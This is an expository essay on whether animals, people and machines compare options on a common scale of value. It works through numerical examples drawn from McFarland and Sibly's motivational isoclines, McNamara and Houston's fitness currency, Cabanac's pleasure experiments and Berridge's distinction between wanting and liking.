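# How agents form preferences, and whether they need a common currency of value

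## What does it mean for an agent to have a common currency?

A hungry and thirsty animal with food on one side and water on the other has to choose which to approach first. The two needs have no obvious unit in common, since one is a shortage of nutrients and the other a shortage of water. A popular answer is that the animal places both options on a single scale of value and goes to the one with the higher value. Biologists, psychologists, economists and neuroscientists call such a scale a common currency, by analogy with money, which lets a shopper compare bread with shoes.

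That answer raises three questions. How does an agent, whether animal, person or machine, come to prefer one thing to another? Does it need a common currency to choose well, or could it manage with several separate scales, or none? If agents can learn preferences from reward, how does that compare with the other ways they could learn what to choose?

Aristotle asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck halfway between food and drink. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave 15 mice a similar choice. They kept the mice short of food and water, held each mouse's head still in front of two spouts, and let it choose hundreds of times. After a certain smell, the direction of the mouse's first lick determined whether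 it got water or salted liquid food.

The mice took the same thing many times in a row and then switched abruptly. If they had always acted on the larger need, they would have brought the two level and then alternated regularly. If they had put one need strictly before the other, they would have eaten until full and then drunk, or the reverse. When the two needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90% of the time, and that choice predicted the next one better than its needs did. Need still mattered, since mice chose water more often the thirstier they were relative to their hunger. But an explanation of their behaviour has to cover which need is larger, how long a mouse stays with one activity, and what makes it leave.

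### Preference, utility, reward and value

Disciplines, and rival theories within a single discipline, use words such as value, reward and utility inconsistently (*Cultural Incentive Learning*, 2025), so some definitions help.

A preference is a state or disposition by which an agent ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are always comparative, so a mouse that wants water has a preference only if it wants water more than something else, such as food. Utility is a number that a theorist (or, on some views, the agent's own nervous system) assigns to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. Reward is the signal that an agent receives after an action and that a learning process works to increase. Value is the worth an agent expects from an option. In reinforcement learning, the part of computer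 science that studies learning from reward by trial and error, value means the total future reward the agent expects.

Water itself is not a reward in this sense. The world supplies the liquid, and mechanisms inside the animal evaluate it, a point that *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) makes about food as well. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed one way in which the evaluation could work. Each regulated bodily quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, its ideal level. The animal's drive is its overall distance from all the set points taken together, and the reward from an outcome is the amount by which the outcome shrinks that distance:

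reward = drive before the outcome − drive after it

If a drink reduces an animal's distance from its set point from 10 to 7, the reward is 3. If the animal has already drunk enough, the same drink can move it further from its set point, and the reward is then negative. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) gives salt as the classic example of this reversal. Eating salt has positive utility for an animal short of sodium, but negative utility once the body is in balance. Keramati and Gutkin's formula already combines hunger and thirst into one number, so anyone who adopts it has assumed a common currency at the level of reward.

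Reward, value and preference can differ even in the simple case of the two spouts. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that salted food gives an animal an immediate reward of 5, but the salt makes it thirstier, which reduces its reward by 4 later. Water gives an immediate reward of 3 and has no later effect. Food has the larger immediate reward, but water has the larger total, 3 against 1, ignoring any discount for delay. An animal that has learned about the salt, and acts on what it has learned, expects more from water and prefers it. Its utilities can be any two numbers that rank water higher, such as 3 and 1 or 70 and 2. An animal that has not yet learned about the salt expects 5 from food, so it prefers food and ends up with less reward than water would have given it.

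### Preferences in behaviour and preferences as internal states

A mouse that has been repeatedly choosing food may keep licking for it even after thirst has become its more pressing need. Whether the mouse still prefers food depends on where one thinks preferences are located.

One tradition infers preferences from choices. Nineteenth-century economists mostly thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure it, and argued that social scientists should make do with how people rank things. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to drop what he called "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and begin from choice alone. He required only that choices satisfy a consistency condition, the weak axiom, under which, roughly, a consumer who picks one bundle of goods over another does not also pick the second over the first. If the choices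 are consistent enough, an economist can construct a ranking from them and treat it as the consumer's preferences. Samuelson named the approach revealed preference ten years later.

Choices alone do not reveal preferences, because they also depend on beliefs. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, imagines two diners who both go to the pizzeria Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, while Tony would rather eat at Vesuvio but thinks it is closed tonight. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. Similarly, a mouse that has learned that the water spout is blocked will go to the food however thirsty it is. An observer could infer the animal's preferences from its choices if they knew its beliefs, or its beliefs if they knew its preferences, but could not infer both from its choices alone. Some preferences also seem impossible to express through any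 choice, such as a preference for winning one lottery prize over another.

These objections count against the claim that preferences are simply patterns of choice, but not against the weaker claim, held by many economists, that choices are evidence of preferences. The behavioural approach also has the advantage of not requiring a theory of what goes on inside the chooser, so even a committee or a firm can have revealed preferences. Guala's own view keeps some of this generality. He holds that preferences are dispositions to choose, given certain beliefs, and that quite different internal causes can underlie the same disposition.

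In the other tradition, a preference is a state inside the agent that helps cause its choices. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, the philosopher David Spurrett uses "preference" for cognitive states that rank the available actions based on what an organism detects about the world and its own body. When the organism is dehydrated, actions that lead to water move up the ranking. The organism need not be conscious of such a state or able to report it. On this view, the mouse's ranking is a fact about its nervous system, and an observer might get that ranking wrong even after watching every lick.

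### What the numbers on a scale mean

The numbers on a scale of value can carry more or less information, whether the scale is in an economist's model or in a brain. For example, utilities of 6 for water, 4 for food and 1 for rest could represent the preferences of an animal that ranks them in that order.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Squaring 6, 4 and 1 gives 36, 16 and 1, which describe the animal's preference order equally well. We therefore can't draw conclusions from the sizes of the steps between options. The step from rest to food is larger than the step from food to water in the first set (3 against 2), but smaller in the second (15 against 20).

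Cardinal scales also represent the sizes of differences. The usual kind is an interval scale, like temperature in degrees Celsius, on which only the unit and the zero point may be changed. Doubling each of the original utilities and adding 10 gives 22, 18 and 12. The steps are now 6 and 4, in the same proportion as before, but the ratios between the utilities have changed. The utility of water was six times that of rest and is now less than twice it. Saying that water is worth six times as much as rest requires a ratio scale, which has a natural zero, as length does.

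The sizes of the differences in utility can affect choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the animal can have either food for certain or a gamble with an even chance of water or rest, and it chooses the option with the higher average utility. With utilities of 6, 4 and 1, the gamble averages 3.5, so the animal takes the food at 4. With 36, 16 and 1, the gamble averages 18.5 against 16 for the food, so it gambles. Its choice changes even though the order of the three outcomes is the same. With the rescaled set of 22, 18 and 12, the gamble averages 17 against 18, so the animal takes the food, as it did with the original numbers. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, turned this idea into a method for measuring utility from choices between gambles, provided that the choices satisfy certain axioms.

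The claim that an agent has a common currency can be modest or strong. An ordinal currency, which only ranks options, is enough for picking the best of several certain outcomes. Weighing a likely meal against an unlikely drink takes something closer to a cardinal currency, which also measures how much better one option is than another. Neither kind may be able to compare some pairs of options. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no single scale measures both. A person who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda may be facing such a pair.

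### Proximal and ultimate currencies

Claims about common currencies also divide into those about behaviour and those about internal states. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, argues that scientists often use the phrase to make quite different claims, and sorts these by what they are meant to explain.

An agent has an ultimate currency if its choices are at least approximately consistent with a single ranking of options, even if nothing inside the agent represents that ranking. Spurrett distinguishes two kinds. In an evolutionary currency, an option's value depends on its contribution to fitness, roughly the organism's success in leaving descendants. In a subjective currency, it depends on the individual's revealed preferences or inferred utilities, whether or not they help it reproduce. For example, laboratory animals will work for sweeteners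 that contain no nutrients, so a sweetener has value in the animal's subjective currency even though it adds nothing to fitness through nutrition.

By Spurrett's definition, an agent has a proximal currency if it has an organised set of internal states that carries information about the values of actions or outcomes, and the process that selects its actions uses that information. A number that a scientist could compute about the agent, but that plays no part in its choices, does not qualify.

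Spurrett's clearest example is an ordinary chess program. It generates a tree of possible moves and replies, assigns a value to the positions it reaches, and selects the move that leads to the best value it has found in the time available. These values must put very different things on one scale. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described an early method for scoring a whole position with a single number. Hsu (2013), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, explains that the score combines the values of the pieces (about 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn) with factors such as how freely the pieces can move, how the pawns are arranged and how safe the king is.

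Suppose that one move wins a knight, worth 3, but exposes the king, which the program counts as a loss of 2. The move nets 1, so the program chooses a quiet move that improves the position by 1.5 instead. A programmer can find these numbers in the machine's memory and change the move by changing them, which is about as direct as evidence for a proximal currency gets. The currency is also distinct from the goal it serves. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the program's score only estimates which result a position will lead to. A program that rated bishops above queens would lose many games, but it would still have a proximal currency.

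We can't read an animal's values directly from its memory, and orderly choices don't prove that it has an internal scale of value. Spurrett's counterexample is the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, which eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but doesn't eat its own eggs while it is laying them. A biologist could describe this in an evolutionary currency, on which surviving offspring outrank a meal. But the slug does not compare the two. During egg-laying it releases a hormone that inhibits the movements of its mouth. Spurrett concludes that this mechanism represents no values, even though the behaviour fits a ranking.

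Settling one conflict with one hormone is much simpler than trading off many goods against each other, as a rat does. The psychologists Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover gave rats a choice between tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats treated a combination of the two as worth roughly the sum of its parts, and Shizgal and Conover inferred that the brain must represent both on one dimension. This is a reasonable inference to the best explanation, and it gets stronger as the trade-offs get richer, because it becomes harder to believe that the brain has a separate override for every conflict. Not everyone accepts it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that intelligent behaviour does not require internal representations of any kind, which would rule out representations of value. Most microeconomists avoid the issue, since their notion of utility concerns only the pattern of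 choices.

Evidence for a proximal currency can also come from sources other than an agent's choices. Neuroscientists look for the common scale directly in brain recordings. Another argument, developed by David McFarland and Richard Sibly in 1975, is that an animal's needs compete for the use of one mouth and one set of legs, which makes it more likely that the animal makes some unified comparison before it acts.

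## What did McFarland and Sibly propose?

In their 1975 paper *The behavioural final common path*, published in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, McFarland and Sibly wanted a general way to describe how an animal's condition and surroundings together determine what it does next. They described the competition between its tendencies geometrically, as a map of the animal's possible states with boundaries where it switches from one behaviour to another.

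### From muscles to whole behaviours

The title adapts a phrase of the physiologist Charles Sherrington. Motor neurons are the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord or brainstem to the muscles and make them contract. Reflexes from the skin, reflexes from other muscles and commands from the brain can move a muscle only through the same motor neurons, so Sherrington called these neurons the final common path.

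In *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System* (1906), Sherrington described what happens when two reflexes need the same path. A dog scratches with its hind leg when something irritates its flank, and pulls the leg up when something hurts its foot. Sherrington triggered both reflexes together in dogs whose spinal cords he had cut. The leg did one thing or the other instead of blending the two. Which reflex won depended on the strength of each stimulus, on fatigue and on the kind of reflex. Responses to painful stimuli tended to win.

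McFarland and Sibly extended the idea from muscles to whole behaviours. They assumed that one can always sort a species' behaviours into classes so that an animal never performs behaviours from two classes at once. A dove, for example, can't use its beak to peck at grain and drink at the same time. Every class of behaviour that the animal has some tendency to perform is a candidate, and the animal performs the one with the strongest tendency.

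Computer scientists who simulate animals adopted the idea. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, placed actions such as sleeping or moving in a certain direction at the level of the behavioural final common path, because they make incompatible demands on the motor system. He argued that without some arbitration, a simulated animal would attempt many incompatible actions at once and its motor commands would be chaotic.

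### Causal factors and isoclines

The strength of a tendency depends on causal factors, which can be internal, such as a shortage of water, or external, such as the sight of a pond. McFarland and Sibly treated each causal factor as one dimension of a space. If the only factors are hunger, thirst, a food cue and a water cue, the space has four dimensions, and the animal's state at any moment is a point in it. The point moves as the animal eats, loses water or walks towards the pond. More recent models also use such a space. *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics*, for example, represents physiological conditions as coordinates, limits them to values a body can have, and assumes they change more slowly than behaviour does.

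A motivational isocline is a line joining all the states in which a given tendency is equally strong, much as a contour line joins places at the same height. If a very hungry animal looking at poor food and a slightly hungry animal looking at excellent food are equally inclined to eat, their states lie on the same feeding isocline.

McFarland's standard example of isoclines from real animals was the courtship of guppies, which Gerard Baerends and his colleagues had studied in 1955. A male guppy's dark markings change with his readiness to court, so the researchers could use them to estimate his internal state. They varied the external stimulus by using females of different sizes. A large female could draw a given display from a male who was not very ready to court, while a smaller female drew it only from a readier male. Each display therefore had its own curve, made up of the combinations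 of female size and male readiness that produced it, with the curves for more intense displays further out.

In *How incentive and deficit determine feeding tendency*, also from 1975, Sibly used the balance between feeding and drinking in hungry and thirsty doves to infer how a dove's food deficit combines with the food on offer. He concluded that the two multiply.

Researchers can now change one causal factor directly. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* (2019) reports that male mice shifted from social contact towards food as their need for calories rose. Mice that had eaten enough made the same shift when the researchers used light to activate neurons that drive hunger. On McFarland and Sibly's map, this moved the animal along the hunger axis without changing its cues. However, activating the neurons before the encounter changed the pattern of behaviour differently from activating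 them during it, so a single coordinate for hunger may leave out something that matters.

The map covers only reversible changes, such as the rise and fall of hunger. Learning changes how strongly a cue affects a tendency, so the isoclines have to be redrawn. McFarland and Sibly's scheme can therefore describe an animal's preferences at a given time, but not how the animal acquired them.

### Feeding against drinking

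Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sibly's multiplication rule holds for both activities:

tendency to feed = hunger × food cue

tendency to drink = thirst × water cue

An animal with a hunger of 6 and a food cue of 2 has a feeding tendency of 12. With a thirst of 4 and a water cue of 3, its drinking tendency is also 12. The animal is at its switching point, where a little more hunger would make it eat and a little less would make it drink. The feeding isocline for 12 also includes a hunger of 4 with a cue of 3, and a hunger of 3 with a cue of 4.

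With a food cue of 2 and a water cue of 3, the two tendencies are equal whenever hunger is 1.5 times thirst. On a graph of hunger against thirst, these points form a straight line through the origin, with feeding on one side and drinking on the other. Doubling the food cue to 4 rotates the line, so that the animal switches when hunger is 0.75 times thirst. If each cue were added to its deficit instead of multiplied by it, better food would shift the line without changing its slope. An experimenter who can measure the deficits in physical units, such as grams of food, can therefore tell the two rules apart by checking whether better food rotates the line or shifts it.

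The example also shows why an animal need not switch after every mouthful. When its tendencies to feed and drink are equal, eating a little should reduce its hunger enough to make it switch to drinking. But if approaching the food raises the food's cue strength from 2 to 3, the feeding tendency rises from 12 to 18, and hunger has to fall from 6 to 4 before the two tendencies are equal again. This could explain some of the persistence of animals that have to walk between food and water, but not much of it in Richman and colleagues' mice, which had both spouts in front of them throughout.

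### What the switching line measures

The number 12 looks like an amount of motivation, but an animal's choices don't establish any amount. Squaring both tendencies leaves every choice as it was:

| Hunger | Feeding and drinking tendencies | The same tendencies squared | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 and 12 | 100 and 144 | Drink |
| 6 | 12 and 12 | 144 and 144 | Either |
| 7 | 14 and 12 | 196 and 144 | Feed |

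Any other increasing transformation would do the same if applied to both tendencies. The switching line therefore fixes an order but not amounts, so the currency it reveals is ordinal.

Whether motivational factors multiply or add depends on the choice of scale. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a theorist who takes logarithms of hunger, thirst, cues and tendencies can replace "hunger times food cue" with a sum and predict the same choices. Sibly's finding that deficit and incentive multiply has a definite meaning only because deficits have physical units. A male guppy's readiness has no such unit, so the curvature of his isoclines partly reflects how the researchers chose to score his markings. Alasdair Houston and McFarland examined this problem in *On the measurement of motivational variables* in 1976.

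The two tendencies must still undergo the same transformation, and in this sense they need a common scale. Squaring only the drinking tendency would raise it from 12 to 144 while the other stayed at 12, and the animal would drink until it was barely thirsty. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls makes a related point in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023). He argues that different rewards must have similar ranges, so that each wins at least some of the time and can contribute to survival. If food rewards ran from 0 to 100 and water rewards only from 0 to 1, an animal that picked the larger number would nearly always eat and could die of thirst.

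An order is also not enough when one action serves two needs. Tyrrell pictures an animal with good food to the west, worth 0.8, and both mediocre food and mediocre water to the east, worth 0.6 each. If the animal is equally hungry and thirsty and adds up the values in each direction, it goes east, which is worth 1.2 against 0.8 for west. Cubing the separate values preserves their order, but west is then worth 0.512 and east 0.216 + 0.216 = 0.432, so the animal goes west. Adding benefits therefore requires a cardinal scale. McFarland and Sibly's switching line does not supply one, because each of its behaviours serves a single need.

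Isoclines lead to a testable prediction. A hunger of 6 with a food cue of 2 and a hunger of 3 with a cue of 4 lie on the same feeding isocline because both balance the same tendency to drink. If the isocline represents a real tendency to feed, both states should also balance the same tendency to groom or to flee. If a sudden noise made the hungrier animal stop eating but not the other one, no single number could describe each animal's tendency to feed, because that tendency would depend on what feeding was competing against. Experiments that pit feeding only against drinking can't reveal this failure.

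### The best order of activities

An isocline describes what an animal tends to do, which may or may not be good for it. In *On the fitness of behavior sequences* (1976), Sibly and McFarland used optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics that finds the best course of action over time, to work out which order of activities would be best for an animal's fitness.

A simple version of the problem shows how this works. Suppose that the harm to an animal at any moment is the sum of its squared deficits:

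harm = hunger² + thirst²

Squaring makes one severe deficit worse than two moderate ones. A hunger of 10 with no thirst gives a harm of 100, while a hunger of 5 with a thirst of 5 gives only 50. The animal can reduce only one deficit at a time and should minimize its total harm over time.

The animal in the earlier example had a hunger of 6 and a thirst of 4. If the cues represent how fast it can feed and drink, eating reduces its hunger by 2 units a minute and drinking reduces its thirst by 3. The rate at which an activity reduces harm is twice the deficit times the rate of intake. That gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 a minute for eating and 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 for drinking, so the animal is again at its switching point. In general, it should choose the activity with the larger product of deficit and intake rate until the two products are equal, then alternate to keep them equal. The multiplication rule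 that Sibly had inferred from the choices of doves is therefore the best rule for an animal with this kind of harm.

The result depends on squaring the deficits. If harm were hunger plus thirst, eating would reduce it by 2 a minute and drinking by 3, so the animal should drink until its thirst was gone, however hungry it was. Harm increases with hunger and thirst under both formulas, but the best sequence differs. A theory of the best sequence must therefore specify how much harm increases as each deficit grows, and the switching line doesn't provide that information.

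In this simple version, the best sequence also has extremely short bouts, because the animal has to keep the two products equal at every moment. Adding a penalty for each change of activity makes longer bouts better, and McFarland later studied such penalties with Simon Larkin. Whether animals come close to the best sequence has to be tested. Even if they do, they may not be calculating harm, since a dove could follow the best sequence by multiplying each deficit by the matching rate of intake, without representing its fitness.

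### Does one body require one scale?

McFarland and Sibly's paper has become a standard citation for the claim that animals need a common currency. The physiologist Michel Cabanac (1992), for example, cites it in *Pleasure the common currency* for the statement that an organism must rank its priorities and "needs a common currency to achieve the ranking". He then adds his own proposal that pleasure is the currency. Spurrett reads the paper more cautiously, as an argument that a bottleneck in control makes a unified representation of value more likely, and notes that others contest it.

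These citations don't establish that McFarland and Sibly used the phrase "common currency". Their terms were causal factors, candidates, tendencies and isoclines. Their scheme ranks different kinds of tendencies by strength, so it is fair to credit them with a common ordinal scale. It is safer to treat the stronger claim, that every animal must have such a scale inside it, as a later reading. Houston, who wrote a book with McFarland on the same approach in 1981, used "common currency" in the title of a 1986 article with John McNamara, where the currency was fitness.

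In that stronger form, the argument has four steps:

1. An animal's behaviours exclude one another, because they need the same body.
2. The animal therefore performs one of them at a time.
3. To settle on one, it has to compare the candidates.
4. To compare them, it has to place them on one scale.

The claim that behaviours exclude one another is secure, though partly by definition, because an observer can count "walking while chewing" as a behaviour of its own. The claim still matters, because if pursuing one goal rules out pursuing another at the same time, time has an opportunity cost, which is the benefit an animal gives up by not doing the next best thing. In *Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation*, Solomon, Conover and Shizgal (2017) estimated this subjective cost for rats that had to hold down a lever for a set total time to earn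 each burst of stimulation, and could not groom, rest or explore while they held it. For longer times, the subjective cost rose in step with the time required. For very short times it hardly changed, and the researchers' explanation is that saving a twentieth of a second doesn't give a rat enough time to do anything else worthwhile.

It is nearly as safe to assume that an animal does one thing at a time, but this doesn't mean that the strongest candidate takes all the time. Solomon and colleagues model the share of time a rat spends working for stimulation as a smooth function of the payoff from the stimulation and the payoff from everything else. When the payoffs are equal, the share is halfway between its minimum and its maximum. Rats don't become sated with this stimulation as they do with food, so satiety can't explain why they leave it to do other things. Either their other tendencies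 build up while they work, or the comparison itself is noisy. *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* (2025) found that male fruit flies facing two competing demands also alternated between them, and that even genetically uniform flies in identical conditions made different choices. The researchers suggest that the flies alternate as they satisfy each drive in turn, but allow that the drives may instead fade at different speeds.

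Whether selection requires comparison is open to dispute. Spurrett's egg-laying sea slug stops eating because a hormone inhibits its mouth, without weighing eggs against food. An animal could also follow a fixed list of priorities, always acting on the highest one that applied. The fruit flies are evidence against a strict list, since they have a hierarchy of needs but depart from it when the context changes. It is hard to see how they could do so unless the strength of one tendency affected whether another was expressed, which is a comparison of some kind. This comparison needn't happen in one place, though. Tyrrell accepts that actions need arbitration but does not assume global control over the systems that propose them. *Natural action selection modeling* describes what a dedicated mechanism would need, including a measure of each action's urgency and a way to resolve conflicts by relative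 urgency, but leaves open whether brains contain such mechanisms.

The step from comparison to a single scale is the weakest. An animal could have one rule for choosing between food and water, another for food and flight, and a third for water and flight, with no common measure across them. The main reason to doubt that animals work this way is the number of rules they would need. Ten behaviours form 45 pairs, each requiring its own rule, whereas an animal with a single scale could make all 45 choices by comparing ten tendencies. An eleventh behaviour would require ten more rules but only one more tendency. This makes a common scale likely for an animal with many needs and one body, but it doesn't show that the animal must have one.

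## Could the currency be fitness or pleasure?

If an animal compares food, water and safety on one scale, that scale should measure something. Many biologists use fitness. Cabanac proposed pleasure, and the philosopher Peter Carruthers has recently defended a related view.

### Fitness as the currency

John McNamara and Alasdair Houston treat fitness as the currency in *The common currency for behavioral decisions* (1986). Spurrett quotes their opening claim that anyone who explains behaviour by its evolutionary advantage "has to find a 'common currency'" for costs and benefits. For example, a small bird choosing where to feed gains grams of food but risks being caught by a hawk, and grams can't be subtracted from a probability of death.

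McNamara and Houston's solution is to convert both into expected future reproduction, the average number of offspring the animal can expect from now on, given its present condition. Food is worth the amount by which it raises this number. Death costs the animal all of it. In its simplest form, the rule is to choose the act with the highest score:

score = (food gained × marginal value of reserves) − (risk of death × value of staying alive)

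In symbols, this is gλ − μV, where g is the food gained, μ is the risk of death, and V is the animal's expected future reproduction if it stays alive. The marginal value of reserves, λ, is the increase in V from one more unit of food.

The rule follows from a short calculation. A bird that feeds and survives can expect V + gλ offspring, and it survives with probability 1 − μ. Before feeding, it can therefore expect (1 − μ)(V + gλ) offspring, or V + gλ − μV − μgλ. The first term is the same wherever the bird feeds, so it doesn't affect the choice. The last term is small when the risk and the gain are small, so the choice depends approximately on gλ − μV.

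Suppose a safe patch offers 1 unit of food with a 0.01 risk of death, and a risky patch offers 3 units with a 0.12 risk. Each extra unit of food is worth 0.5 to a well-fed bird and 1 to a hungry one. Staying alive is worth 10 to the well-fed bird and 8 to the hungry one, which may starve anyway.

| Bird | Patch | Value of food | Cost of danger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-fed | Safe | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 | 0.4 |
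| Well-fed | Risky | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Hungry | Safe | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Hungry | Risky | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.12 × 8 = 0.96 | 2.04 |

The two patches score equally when λ is 5.5% of V. For the well-fed bird λ is 5% of V, so it should feed in the safe patch, while for the hungry bird λ is 12.5% of V, so it should feed in the risky one.

By these scores, the well-fed bird loses only 0.1 by choosing the wrong patch, while the hungry bird loses 1.12. According to *Neuroethology of Decision Making* (2012), natural selection strongly favours decision mechanisms that follow the best strategy when the decision has a large effect on fitness. We should therefore expect hungry birds to choose more accurately than well-fed birds, for which the two patches are nearly equal in value.

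This currency supplies the cardinal scale that McFarland and Sibly's switching line lacks, and it has a natural zero, which is no future offspring.

Finding λ and V is the difficult part. A theorist can start at a later date, such as the beginning of the breeding season, when they know how an animal's reserves translate into offspring. They then work backwards to find the best act at each earlier moment, assuming the animal will choose well afterwards. A bird that can expect safe, plentiful food tomorrow has less reason to take a risk today.

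The bird could approximate the best policy without doing any of this, by feeding in the open only when its reserves are low.

### Cabanac's experiments on pleasure

Cabanac complained that ethologists' theories of the best behaviour never mention how an animal decides. He proposed that animals and people do whatever gives them the largest sum of pleasures, with displeasures counted as negative.

Pleasure changes with the body's needs, which would help it serve as a common currency. Moderate warmth on the skin is pleasant to someone who is too cold but unpleasant to someone too hot. Food that tastes good to a hungry person becomes neutral or unpleasant after a large meal. Cabanac called this dependence on internal state alliesthesia.

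Explaining choices by pleasure is circular if researchers infer the pleasure from those choices. Cabanac avoided this in his human experiments by collecting ratings and choices in separate sessions. In one experiment, people tasted 25 mixtures that combined five levels of sweetness with five of sourness, and rated the pleasantness of each quality separately. They later mixed their own samples, with either the sweetness or the sourness fixed. Cabanac gives the results for one participant, whose choices fell in the most pleasant zones eight times out of ten.

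In another experiment, people in swimsuits walked on a treadmill in a climatic chamber. They controlled either the slope or the temperature, while Cabanac fixed the other. One participant chose a 23.5% slope when the air was at 10°C, and an air temperature of 26°C when the treadmill was level. These choices matched the sum of the participant's earlier ratings for fatigue and temperature. However, walking uphill also warms the body, so the experiment doesn't test a trade-off between two unrelated goods.

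Money and cold are less closely related. Cabanac and a colleague paid people for each period they stayed in a cold chamber, and in a later study he paid people to endure pain from tensing their thigh muscles. People held out longer for higher pay, but the relation was logarithmic, so each doubling of the pay added about the same amount of time. Cabanac assumed that people stopped when the discomfort exceeded the pleasure of the money they expected, but he describes ratings only of the discomfort.

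Cabanac's best test used a video game and 12 participants. In one session they played for an hour and rated their pleasure every five minutes. In another they rated how pleasant the temperature was while a chamber cooled from 25°C to 7°C. In a third they played while the chamber cooled, and could leave whenever they wanted. Cabanac predicted that they would leave when the displeasure of the cold equalled the pleasure of the game. For example, if someone had rated the game at a steady 20, and the cold at −20 after half an hour, he would have predicted that they would leave after 30 minutes.

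The predicted and actual times had a correlation of about 0.98, and people stayed about five minutes longer than predicted on average. Their heart rate, blood pressure and body temperatures did not predict when they left. In Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004), Cabanac left out this delay and described people as stopping as soon as their displeasure just outweighed their pleasure. He had earlier explained the delay by saying that people have no reason to leave when the two are balanced, and need a few more minutes for the cold to become clearly worse.

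This is good evidence that people can compare a game with the cold on one scale, but it doesn't show that pleasures add. The prediction depends only on when the two ratings become equal in size, so it needs only an ordinal scale. Cabanac's experiment on walking discomfort bears more directly on addition. People climbed 300 metres on a treadmill, adjusting its speed or slope. In the results he presents for one participant, the chosen settings fitted the sum of chest and leg discomfort better than either alone.

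Cabanac also tested rats. They had ordinary food in a warm shelter, but could run 16 metres through air at −15°C to reach tastier food. They made repeated short trips, and got up to half of that day's nutrients in the cold when the food was tastiest, but went only once or twice for less appealing food. Cabanac concluded that the rats were weighing the displeasure of the cold against the pleasure of the food. But rats can't rate their pleasure, so here he had to infer it from their choices.

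### Pleasure as a representation of value

Carruthers (2023) argues in *On Valence* that people compare options by their valence, the good or bad aspect that pains, pleasures, emotions and moods have in common. In his account, each option people imagine produces some positive or negative valence, and they generally choose the one with the highest total unless it conflicts with a goal they already have.

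Valence doesn't have to be conscious. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers (2025) gives the example of the signals about sugar and fat that the gut sends to the brain. Cabanac's participants could rate only the pleasure they were aware of, so their ratings test only part of Carruthers's claim.

Carruthers also thinks "common scale" may be a better term than "common currency". The brain processes positive and negative valence in largely separate networks, so he doubts that they lie on one line with a neutral midpoint. An agent can still weigh one against the other. Cabanac assumes a single line in his sums, so −20 for the cold cancels 20 for the game.

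Carruthers (2024), in *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"*, a short piece about his book, accepts that pleasure settles every choice but rejects the conclusion that people only ever act for the sake of their own pleasure, a view called motivational hedonism. He argues that pleasure is a perception-like representation of value. The pleasure of tasting a ripe strawberry represents the strawberry as good, which makes it seem worth eating more. Similarly, the pleasure someone anticipates from saving a life makes the rescue seem valuable in itself, and they can act for that reason without seeking the pleasure.

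The philosophers Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward instead hold that valence is a command about the experience itself, with the content "more of me" or "less of me". On that view, choices guided by valence would aim at certain experiences. Carruthers replies that a horrible accident draws people's gaze, whereas a command to have less of the experience should make them look away. This isn't decisive, because curiosity could override the command. His other main argument is that we would expect to find commands in the brain networks that initiate actions and maintain goals, but neuroscientists find valence signals mostly outside those networks.

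Carruthers holds that pleasure represents adaptive value, meaning a contribution to inclusive fitness, which counts effects on an organism's relatives as well as on its own reproduction. He argues that choosing by valence works only because valence carries information about what helps or harms the organism. That information explains why valence came to guide decisions, and on several current theories of mental representation, valence therefore represents adaptive value. Someone who rejects those theories can accept that pleasure tracks fitness without accepting that it represents fitness.

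### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have found that the pursuit of a reward and the enjoyment of it can occur separately. They call the motivational pull of a reward "wanting" and its pleasurable impact "liking". The quotation marks indicate that neither has to be conscious. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson attribute "wanting" to large, robust brain systems that use dopamine, and "liking" to smaller, more fragile systems that do not need it. *‘Liking’ and ‘wanting’ food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes "hedonic hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre that amplify pleasure.

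Rats and human infants both smack their lips at pleasant tastes, which gives researchers a measure of liking that doesn't depend on choice. *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft that shares Carruthers's account of valence, summarises experiments that used this measure. Stimulating a liking area in an animal's brain strengthens this reaction without making the animal eat more. Suppressing the area weakens the reaction, but the animal eats as much as before. Stimulating a wanting area makes the animal eat more vigorously and work harder for food, without changing its reactions of pleasure.

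This creates a problem for Cabanac's evidence from rats. Berridge and Robinson (1998) treat choice and working for a reward as measures of wanting, and facial and bodily reactions as measures of liking. By that standard, a rat's run through freezing air to reach tasty food shows how much the rat wants the food, but not how much it likes it.

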